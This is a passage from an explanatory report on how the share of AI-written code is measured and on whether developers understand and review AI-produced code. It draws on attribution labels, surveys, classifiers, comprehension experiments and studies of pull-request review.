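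Redwood Research also asked Anthropic to publish the number in a more formal document, with an exact account of what the number included and how Anthropic measured it. Anthropic's footnote meets part of that request by giving the unit and the scope, but it doesn't give the matching rules or the size of the gaps in attribution.

The merged share is more useful than the 90% figure to a reader worried about declining understanding, because the extra code counted in the 90% is mostly throwaway code, which creates little cognitive debt.

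### Labels that agents leave behind

Researchers who can't see a company's internal records can still search public code for traces of AI authorship and count them. Many coding agents leave such traces, for instance by adding a line to the commit that names the AI as co-author or by committing from their own account.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted commits attributed to AI in an archive of 180 million repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and its history. In the projects it followed from December 2025, these commits grew from 1.6% of activity to 6.7% by March 2026, excluding simple automated bots. That is far below any share the AI companies report for themselves, and well below GitHub's figure for the same month, when agents opened 17% of pull requests on the platform. The paper's figure and GitHub's cover different projects and different units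 (commits and pull requests), so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

A label applies to a whole commit or pull request, so it can't separate the agent's lines from a person's lines in the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows how much the share depends on whether pull requests or lines are counted, even when the rule for identifying AI's work stays the same. In the second quarter of 2026, across 1,152 repositories, AI pull requests made up 16.4% of merged pull requests but 20.6% of merged lines, which suggests that they were larger than average. Some other choices hardly mattered. The AI share of submitted pull requests was 16.8% when repositories with more contributors had more weight, and 17.2% when every pull request counted equally.

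| Period | Share of submitted pull requests | Share of merged pull requests | Share of submitted lines | Share of merged lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 10.3% | 8.8% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 16.8% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 20.6% |

Within each quarter, the highest of these shares is between 1.4 and 2 times the lowest. Each share grew at least fivefold over the six months, so the choice of unit can't explain the growth.

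The main weakness of labels is that AI-written code can go unlabeled. People don't label the half-line completions they accept, and they can turn off or delete an agent's signature. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched public code in February 2024 for comments crediting one of four AI tools, and found 82,413 files. ChatGPT accounted for 91.7% of them and GitHub Copilot, then mainly a completion tool, for 6.9%. The difference probably reflects how people used the tools more than how much code each one wrote. Someone who copies a whole function from a chatbot may credit the tool, but hardly anyone would do so for the end of a line. The study warns that explicit credits probably catch only a fraction of AI-assisted code.

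Some large collections of labelled commits can't be used to calculate the share of code written by AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analysed about 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 public repositories, but it chose the repositories because they contained AI commits, so its data can show what AI code looks like but not how common it is.

Better labels on AI-written code would remove much of the guesswork. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification that Cursor proposed in January, sets out a shared format for recording which code came from an AI and linking it to the conversation that produced it. A record of the conversation would be more useful than the count, since it could show whether the person had asked about the design or just told the agent to continue. The format would need support from competing tools to be of much use.

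### Asking the developers

Surveys can cover companies that publish no figures of their own. The best-known survey result is Sonar's average of 42% for 2025. EconoTimes reports that 979 of the 1,149 participants answered the question about AI's share of their code, and that all 1,149 had used AI at work in the previous year. The figure therefore leaves out developers who don't use AI, so the average for the whole profession must have been lower.

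Averaging developers' individual percentages can misstate the share of code written by AI, because it counts each developer equally no matter how much code they write. Suppose one developer writes 100 lines with an AI share of 80%, and another writes 1,000 lines with a share of 20%. Their average is 50%, but AI wrote 280 of their 1,100 lines, or about 25%. If heavy users of AI write more code than their colleagues, the average understates AI's share.

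EconoTimes also reports a survey that Hanover Research conducted for New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools. Of 200 American technology managers, 67% put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%. The managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for programming. The question included code that AI had "significantly refactored", meaning reorganised without changing what it does. That wording could count code that people wrote and understood years ago as AI's. Managers also work less directly with the code than the people in Sonar's survey, many of whom were describing their own work.

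Nobody has checked these estimates against records from the same people, and there is some reason for caution. Anthropic, discussing its own staff survey, cites research by the evaluation group METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. People may be better at remembering who wrote the code than at judging the time they saved, but there is little reason to rely on memory when the tool keeps a log.

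### Classifiers

A classifier is used to identify AI-written code from the code itself. Researchers usually train one on examples written by people and by AI until it can distinguish them by features such as naming, layout and comments. They then run it on code of unknown origin. Because it doesn't require labels or company records for that code, it is the only one of these methods that could in principle detect a completion that nobody declared.

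Every classifier makes errors, and their effect on the measured share depends on how much of the code AI wrote. For example, if AI wrote 10% of the functions, a classifier that recognises 85% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones would report 13% (8.5 points from the AI functions it caught and 4.5 from false alarms). If AI wrote 80%, it would report 69%. It would therefore overstate the low share, understate the high one, and make the growth between them look smaller than it was.

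Researchers can correct for this if they know the two error rates. With *m* for the measured share, *t* for the fraction of AI code that the classifier catches and *f* for the fraction of human code that it wrongly flags,

true share = (m − f) ÷ (t − f)

For the first case this gives (0.13 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is the correct share. The correction fails if the error rates change, and they may well change, because new models write differently from the ones in the training examples and people who work with AI every day may pick up its style.

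*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study of public code, uses developers' comments instead of relying on style alone. The team began with comments that mention one of 11 AI tools. Such a comment is weak evidence by itself, since developers may also mention ChatGPT when their program sends questions to it. The team therefore filtered the comments with a set of rules, used a small OpenAI model to classify whether AI had been involved in writing the code in unclear cases, and labelled the last uncertain files by hand.

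Mao and colleagues also checked samples themselves. Of 100 files that the rules had accepted, 88 involved AI, and of 100 that the rules had rejected, 95 didn't. For the model's decisions, the numbers were 85 and 93. These are respectable results for a search, but they only measure how well the method interprets comments. The search misses any file in which the developer never mentioned AI, however much of it an AI wrote, so they don't offer an overall share.

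They distinguish "AI-generated" code, written entirely by an AI, from "AI-involved" code, which may mix an AI's edits with a person's. They consider AI-generated code difficult, if not impossible, to isolate accurately in a real codebase. To approximate it, they worked out which function or file each comment referred to, and in a further check they were right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. They took human code for comparison from before the first sign of AI in each project, because more recent unlabelled code might still be partly AI-written. Company dashboards, by contrast, count every unrecognised line as human.

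They also found that, on more than 50 measures of the code, the differences between AI's work and people's were much smaller in real projects than in earlier laboratory studies. Smaller differences make it harder for a classifier to tell the two apart. The comparison covers only developers who credit the AI in a comment, and they may be more careful than most, so the result may not hold for all AI code.

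### One change of 100 lines

Different methods can give very different shares for the same piece of work. Suppose an engineer merges a change that adds 100 lines, each 40 characters long.

- An agent wrote 40 of the lines, and she left them as they were.
- The agent wrote another 10, and she retyped half of each one.
- For 10 lines she typed the first half and accepted a completion for the rest.
- She typed 10 lines in full.
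- She pasted 10 lines from another file.
- A conventional program produced the last 20, which are in a lock file.

She typed 800 characters in total: 200 over the agent's work, 200 at the start of the completed lines and 400 in the lines she wrote entirely herself. Completions supplied 200 characters, and 1,800 of the agent's characters remain.

| Method | AI's part | Everything counted | Share | Follows |
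|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, completions only | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| Merged lines matched to the agent, lock file included | 40 | 100 | 40% | Anthropic's footnote |
| Merged lines matched to the agent, lock file excluded | 40 | 80 | 50% | Anthropic's rules for customers |
| Lines matched to the agent or to completions | 50 | 100 | 50% | Cursor |
| Bytes, completions and agent | 2,000 | 2,800 | 71% | Cognition |
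| Her own estimate of lines that AI wrote or significantly assisted | 60 | 80 | 75% | Sonar's question |
| Pull requests with at least one AI line | 1 | 1 | 100% | Anthropic's rules for customers |

The table depends on some assumptions about details the documentation doesn't cover. One is that the completions come from a different company's tool in the rows that match only the agent's lines. Another is that Anthropic matches lines for its internal figure the same way it does for customers. The table also depends on Cursor's editor counting a half-completed line as AI's and including the lock file in the total. The engineer's estimate depends on the assumption that she remembers accurately and ignores the lock file.

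Two of the methods give 50% only by coincidence. One leaves out both the completions and the lock file, and the other includes both. If the lock file had been 60 lines long instead of 20, the first would still give 50%, but the second would give 36%. The pull request method would still give 100% if the agent had written only one line, and a co-author label on the change would have the same effect.

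Her understanding of the change is the same in every row. Using one method consistently would not help much. Suppose that before merging she uses an editor command to rename a few variables throughout the agent's 40 lines, without reading them. If the new names alter more than 20% of the text, the agent's lines no longer qualify under Anthropic's rules for customers, and the share falls from 50% to zero even though she knows no more about the code than before.

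## Do people understand code less well when AI wrote it for them?

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academic staff and professional developers on code they had written themselves, code they had produced with an AI chat, and code they had never seen. In a survey of 95 earlier experiments on code comprehension, the team found none that had tested programmers on their own code. Apart from some work with people learning to program, researchers seem to have assumed that programmers understood what they had written.

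Each participant had three small Java programming tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices based on customer type and order size. They did one task alone, did another with the chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which condition, so that an easy task or growing tiredness would not favour one condition. They also hid the purpose of the experiment from participants, who thought it was about code quality and efficiency and so had no special reason to study the code. Participants had to get their programs to pass a set of tests before moving on.

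The researchers then planted errors by hand, four in each program a participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the remaining task. A typical error was a number off by one, a reversed condition, or a minus sign in place of a plus. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, without any tools.

| Measure | Own code | Code produced with the AI chat | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
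| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found (modelled) | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times per error are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the tasks, their order and the participants' experience. Participants were much quicker with the AI-produced code than with the unseen code, and the statistical evidence for that difference is strong. They were quicker still with their own code, but this difference is smaller and less certain. Their estimated time per error was 21.7% lower than with the AI-produced code, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 38%.

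These results support the claim that writing code builds a mental model of it. They also suggest that people build a good part of that model when they prompt an AI, judge its answers and fit them into a program. But the comparison with unseen code is imperfect evidence for this, because participants may have understood the code they wrote with the chat better partly because they knew the problem better. They had spent a quarter of an hour on that problem, but had only read the description of the one that went with the unseen code.

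Participants needed 14 and a half minutes on average to program with the chat and almost 25 minutes without it, a saving of ten minutes against the 30 seconds they lost in the later search. Oertel and colleagues describe the resulting cognitive debt as small and promptly repaid. But participants also missed 20% of the errors in the AI-produced code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and a missed error can lose a company far more than the ten minutes saved.

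### Typing, thinking and getting stuck

Writing code involves working out a solution, typing it and fixing what goes wrong, and these steps may not contribute equally to understanding. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides some evidence on this from an experiment with 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

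The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group in its summary, but its chart shows about 65% for the other group, which fits the 15-point gap better. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

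The quiz was about Trio, so it measured how well people had learned a new skill more than how well they understood the programs they had just finished. It is still relevant to comprehension, because someone who doesn't know how a library works can't reliably tell what code using it will do. The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code.

Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median participant without AI hit three errors, and the median participant with AI hit one. Some of these errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing those required learning something about it. Similarly, five of Oertel's participants said they knew where to look for the planted errors because of mistakes they had made while programming.

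Typing seems to matter much less. In the AI group, nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine copied it out by hand, and the two sets of quiz scores hardly differed. The comparison is small, but it fits Naur's emphasis on design rather than typing. It also suggests a problem with measuring AI's share of code by typed characters, because that method would count the hand-copied code as written by a person.

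### Existing code and coding agents

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing software. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues had fifteen graduate students add features to a 3,818-line web application, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. On questions about the application, they scored 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

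Copilot therefore made the students faster without improving their understanding of the application, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it harmed their understanding. With 15 people whose scores varied by about three points, a real loss of one point would probably have gone unnoticed. The fixed order also makes the result harder to interpret. By the second round, the students knew the application better, which should have raised their scores, but they were also nearing the end of a session of almost two hours. Most of the questions were about code already in the application, which neither the students nor Copilot had written.

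In an experiment with 21 participants, Alakmeh and colleagues, a group that includes Storey, also found no major difference in comprehension between working with AI and working without it. Oertel and colleagues report that this average hid differences between participants. Those who let the AI steer them did well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to show comprehension or apply what they had done to a new task.

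Coding agents can leave people with less to do than chats and completion tools. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 54 computer science students, who built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code while able to see only a few short extracts of it.

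The agent group had finished more of the game in less time, but it did worse on three of the four kinds of question. When the students had to pick out names that appeared in their code, the agent group scored 70% and the chatbot group 79%. When they had to say what a piece of their code was for, the agent group scored 63% and the chatbot group 86%. The gap was widest when they had to pick their own code from two pieces that did the same thing. The agent group was right 59% of the time and the chatbot group 96%, when guessing would give 50%.

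The 23-point gap on what the code was for is more worrying than people's failure to recognise the exact wording of their code, which isn't a serious loss if they know what the code does.

However, on questions about what would happen if someone changed a line, the agent group scored 74% and the chatbot group 75%. Predicting the effect of a change is close to what Naur and Storey mean by understanding a system, so this result weakens the experiment as proof that agents destroy understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that the agent group understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. The way the questions were written may also explain the result, because each came with the relevant extract, and a good web programmer could answer some from that alone. One, for example, required only knowing that a script can't find a page element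 after someone has renamed it. Such questions may test general skill more than knowledge of a particular program.

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games, and this time everyone had only the limited chatbot. If the agent group understood its code less well, it should have found this harder, but the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues explain this with a statistical model in which two effects roughly cancel out. The agent group started from more complete code, which raised its score by about 18 percentage points, but its weaker comprehension lowered the score by about 20. This explanation is unproven because the experiment did not vary comprehension separately from the tool. If it is right, though, a team could lose understanding for some time before the loss showed in its work.

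The agent group also had more code to understand. Its JavaScript files, which held most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the chatbot group. Within the agent group, people with shorter files understood them better.

AI's code might be harder to read than people's for reasons other than its length. Eight of Oertel's participants, mostly novices, complained of unfamiliar functions, needless complexity or a solution they would not have chosen. But Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026), in *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, found that people and three coding agents used basic and advanced language features in similar proportions in Python code contributed to the same public projects. Basic features made up more than 88% of the code in both cases, and advanced ones less than 2%. The study did not measure the code's design, so an agent's program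 could still be confusing as a whole. Still, the result makes it less likely that difficult code explains most of the gap in comprehension.

### How people used the AI

In every experiment, people with the same AI tool differed widely in how much they understood. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of their AI group and sorted 24 people by how they used the assistant.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
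|---|---|---|---|
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

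The twelve people who asked for concepts or explanations did about as well as the group without AI. The two people with the highest average let the assistant write their code, as the four full delegators did, but differed mainly in the questions they asked afterwards. Their average was more than twice the delegators', even though the share of code written by AI could be the same in both groups.

Qiao and colleagues divided their students into higher and lower scorers and compared what they did while using Copilot. The higher scorers went back from writing code to looking at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the lower scorers. They also spent twice as large a share of their time writing code. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time looking at Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher scorers. One student who passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 15 on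 comprehension reported having essentially copied and pasted Copilot's first solution.

In Balepur and colleagues' agent group, six students sometimes accepted the agent's edits by sending the next prompt, and they averaged 62% on the comprehension questions. The seven who at some point accepted edits file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. Students who phrased their requests in technical terms understood more than those who copied the requirements into the prompt.

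Nobody assigned these habits at random, so they may not have caused the difference. The students who accepted edits file by file had also scored higher on a web programming quiz before the experiment, averaging 71% compared with 60% for those who let edits through unchecked. Programmers may be more likely to check the AI's code when they already know enough to follow it, and to trust it when they don't. The groups are also very small. To find out whether the habits themselves help, researchers would have to tell some people to ask for explanations or check every file, and others not to.

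The most relevant evidence comes from an analysis that Oertel and colleagues added after the experiment. For each program that a participant had produced with the chat, they calculated the percentage of lines that also appeared in the AI's answers, which is an AI-authored share for a single small program. They also calculated how much of the wording of the participant's prompts was copied from the task description, as a rough sign of low engagement. People with a higher share took longer to find the planted errors, and so did people who had copied more. The link between a higher share and slower searches was stronger among people who had copied more.

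For one person and one program, then, the share of code written by AI was somewhat informative about comprehension, and more so when combined with a measure of how people had worked. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it rests on 35 programs, so another team would need to repeat it before anyone relied on it. Surprisingly, participants who rated themselves as more proficient with AI tools took longer to find the errors. They may have been more used to accepting what the AI gave them, but with so few people the result could also be a coincidence.

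### Whether people noticed

People seem to know that they generally understand AI's code less well, but they often fail to notice it in a particular case. Before searching for errors, 33 of Oertel's participants rated how well they understood each program they had produced. Eighteen rated their own code and the AI-produced code equally, 12 rated their own code higher, and 3 rated it lower. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for both programs. The ratings were still somewhat informative, because each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per error.

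In interviews after the search, all the participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than code they write. By then the researchers had told them what the experiment was about, which may have encouraged that answer. Nine said that generated code usually feels more like unknown code. Another participant said that code written by people was easier to follow and gave the unseen program as an example, though an AI had also written that program.

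Balepur's agent group also reported weaker understanding than the chatbot group. Across both groups, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people without AI felt they had learned more, and some in the AI group wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Ten of Qiao's 15 students said Copilot had not helped them understand the application.

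People who notice that they understand AI-written code less well don't necessarily try to understand it better. Oertel and colleagues expected that participants might spend some of the time the chat saved them checking its code more thoroughly, but the screen recordings showed no clear difference in how people checked the two programs. Ten participants admitted that they had looked over the generated code only superficially. One had stopped as soon as the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self". Balepur's students said they would rather use the agent again than the chatbot, even though they recognised that they understood less with it. That choice is sensible in an experiment, since the students would never need the code again.

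### How far the results carry

| Experiment | Participants | AI | Test | Score when people mostly wrote the code | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and professionals | Chat (Qwen3-32B) | Errors found in the code they produced | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers | Chat (GPT-4o) | Quiz on a new library | About 65% | About 50% |
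| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | Questions on an existing application | 52% | 48% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent, compared with a limited chatbot (both GPT-4.1) | Saying what pieces of their own code were for | 86% | 63% |

All of the differences point in the same direction, although Qiao's could easily be due to chance. The tests are too different for an average of the scores to mean anything.

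The programs that participants wrote were tiny by professional standards. Three of Oertel's participants saw little or no difference in comprehension for tasks of this size, but expected one for larger tasks. They could well be right, because in a large system people also have to know how the parts fit together, which is what Storey's student team could not explain. On the other hand, professionals may work on the same system for years and have many chances to learn what they missed at first, which participants in the experiments did not have.

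The AI systems were also weaker than the ones that now write most of the code at companies such as Google and Anthropic. Oertel's team used a fairly small model with its reasoning mode switched off. In ten trials beforehand, it never solved the grading task at the first attempt from the description alone, so participants probably had to work out what was wrong and learned something about the code by doing so. A better model would have spared them that work. Oertel and colleagues think this could increase cognitive debt, but that a better model could also reduce it by writing code closer to what the developer expects.

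Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chats do, because people put less thought into using them. Balepur's results are compatible with that, but the study compared an agent with a chatbot deliberately limited so that people had to write code. It doesn't show how an agent compares with an ordinary chat or with no AI. An experiment comparing all three on the same task, with a current model, would be far more informative about what happened as companies moved from completions to agents.

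All the participants in two of the four experiments in the table were students, as were some of those in Oertel's. But there is little sign that experience protects people. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, including among people who had programmed for seven years or more. In Oertel's, people took about 5% more time per error for each additional year of professional experience. That may be due to chance in a small sample, since people who rated their programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale took 37% less time.

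Differences in motive may matter more than those in experience. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat 150 dollars and told them to work as fast as possible, and no one had to maintain the code afterwards. Developers who will have to fix the code when it fails have a much better reason to study it, so the gap could be smaller at work than in the laboratory, at least where employers allow the time.

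The evidence on professionals at work comes from their own accounts, with no comparable test. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior developers, most participants said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, junior developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, but they still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture. These developers may be losing skill at coding while still learning how their system works.

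Researchers are also finding it hard to get people to work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without it used it despite explicit warnings. For the main study, they switched to a platform that let them record participants' screens. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly to avoid the same problem. Without such precautions, the two groups would be more alike than they should be, and any loss of understanding would look smaller than it was.

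All four teams tested people in the same session in which they had programmed, while their memory was fresh. Oertel's participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-produced code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have partly measured recall. Programmers forget the wording of their own code, so some of the advantage of having written it probably disappears within months. They may remember their design reasons longer, and those are more useful to someone who has to change the code a year later. A test after six months could separate memory of the wording from memory of the reasons.

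At work, programmers mostly share a codebase with colleagues. When someone adds new code, everyone else starts with little understanding of it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Using AI affects how well the author understands the code. Authors used to know their code about as well as Oertel's participants knew their own. An author who uses a chat knows it somewhat less well, and one who uses an agent that needs little guidance perhaps knows it hardly better than the rest of the team. Because colleagues turn to the author when the code fails or needs changing, a moderate loss in one person's understanding could affect all of them. None of the four experiments in the table tested whether participants could explain their code to someone else.

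## Does reviewing AI-written code restore the understanding?

Companies that publish a high share of AI-written code often add that engineers review it. If the person who prompted an agent knows little about the resulting code, reading it carefully before the merge could make up for that. Review has long done more than catch errors. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists passing on knowledge, training newcomers and keeping a team aware of what its members are changing among the purposes of review.

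Before AI, a reviewer who didn't follow a change could ask the person who wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, says a core assumption of code review is that identifiable people can understand, explain and maintain what they submit. If an agent worked out the design, the reviewer may be the first person to find out why the code is the way it is. Most of the practitioners initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less and gave more weight to the expertise of whoever had prompted the AI. But they reported much the same range of checks as for code written by people.

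### What an approval can mean

An approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer read every line or only saw that the tests passed. For *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, researchers privately asked two engineers whether they read every changed line of agent-built pull requests. They also asked whether the engineers knew when an agent had prepared a pull request that came from a colleague's account. The company's records didn't show the answer to either question.

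*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 63% of developers said they compare an agent's output with the requirements, which they can do by running the program. Only 56% said they inspect the diff, which shows the changed lines, and 53% said they concentrate on understanding the approach, while 38% mentioned relying on automated tests. Of the 202 developers who answered a question about reading code line by line, 140 agreed that it can't keep up with the code agents produce.

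Reviewers at Google still had to check every line by hand in 2025, even when the author had used AI to produce a huge change, according to Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions*. The paper, written for Google's software delivery research programme, DORA, draws on comments from 1,110 Google engineers. One complained that reviewing a colleague's code is "so much harder than writing it" and that AI was increasing the amount to review. So the policy behind "approved by engineers" may well have required a full reading, but whether reviewers can follow such a policy depends on how much code they receive.

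### What happened when one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of those pull requests as AI-authored.

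The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues also found that reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half.

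Because the total tripled, the percentages alone are misleading. The table converts them into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The company's engineers were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed had risen about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This is what one would expect if reviewers had to spread a fixed amount of attention over far more code. They may have learned as much about new code each month as they used to and still have built up cognitive debt.

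A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code. The reviewer may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. Half of the company's pull requests were silently approved even before the target existed, so human review there had never been consistently thorough.

Some findings on review time are more encouraging. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments, without more rounds of revision. He et al. take this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. But some of the extra time may be waiting, since the measure includes time when reviewers are doing other work. The pull requests labeled as AI-authored could also have been harder changes.

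The company handled the extra volume mainly by bypassing its human reviewers. Among merged pull requests that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the increase. Late in the study, the company began letting some changes through with only an AI review and automatic approval. It was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so most companies probably haven't gone as far.

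### Public projects give a mixed picture

Studies of public code disagree about whether people look at what agents write. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Of the pull requests that had a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents.

These figures are weaker evidence of how projects treat AI-written code than they seem, because many small projects review hardly anything. Among projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of the people's. Based on their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

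About a quarter of the comments people wrote on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's pull requests. A reviewer can give such an instruction without understanding the code. However, the category that Duma and colleagues call human review also includes messages like "thanks" and "done", so it doesn't measure careful reading either.

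Agarwal and colleagues report the opposite trend from the one at He's company. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. People may have been careless with agents' code at first and then begun to treat it like anyone else's. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

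The answer also depends on whether the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer. According to Agarwal and colleagues, that person was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, and the comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. If that person counts as the author, agents' code gets less independent review than people's. If that person counts as an independent reviewer, it gets more. The difference is important to a company that wants a second opinion. A careful reading by the person who started the agent still helps understanding a good deal, because it leaves at least one person who knows the code, but it doesn't spread that knowledge to anyone else.

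Other traces of review are just as hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from agents and found that 79% had no visible exchange of feedback or changes by a reviewer. People visibly intervened in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub Copilot but in only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. The difference probably arose because many Codex users corrected the agent before the pull request existed, where the researchers couldn't see it, and not because they cared so much less.

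Approval can also depend on who submits the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make software faster, found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. In one project, an agent's proposal to delete two lines stalled for lack of approval. When a developer later proposed deleting the same two lines, a colleague approved it in seven minutes. The colleague may have trusted that the developer understood the change, which was a reasonable shortcut when people wrote the code they submitted.

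Two large counts of review activity also suggest different things about how closely people review AI-written code. Zhong and colleagues, as summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code by people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. It fell for the rest even though people were still reviewing about 80% of them, as they had in 2024.

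The two counts are compatible, because AI-written code could get more discussion than other code while all code gets less than it used to. The comment rate fell both for pull requests declared to contain AI-written code and for the rest, so the most likely cause is the growing volume of code, although some of the rest surely contained undeclared AI-written code. Comments per line may also have fallen because automated tools now make the routine comments, or because AI takes more lines to do the same thing.

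### When an AI does the reading

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this overstates the productivity gain, but code takes time to review whether or not it is useful. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing in 2024 would need eight hours a day to cover the same share of the code at the same pace.

Anthropic writes that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it. It expects this once AI's code is as good as people's, but the same article says many of Anthropic's staff think the two are already roughly equal.

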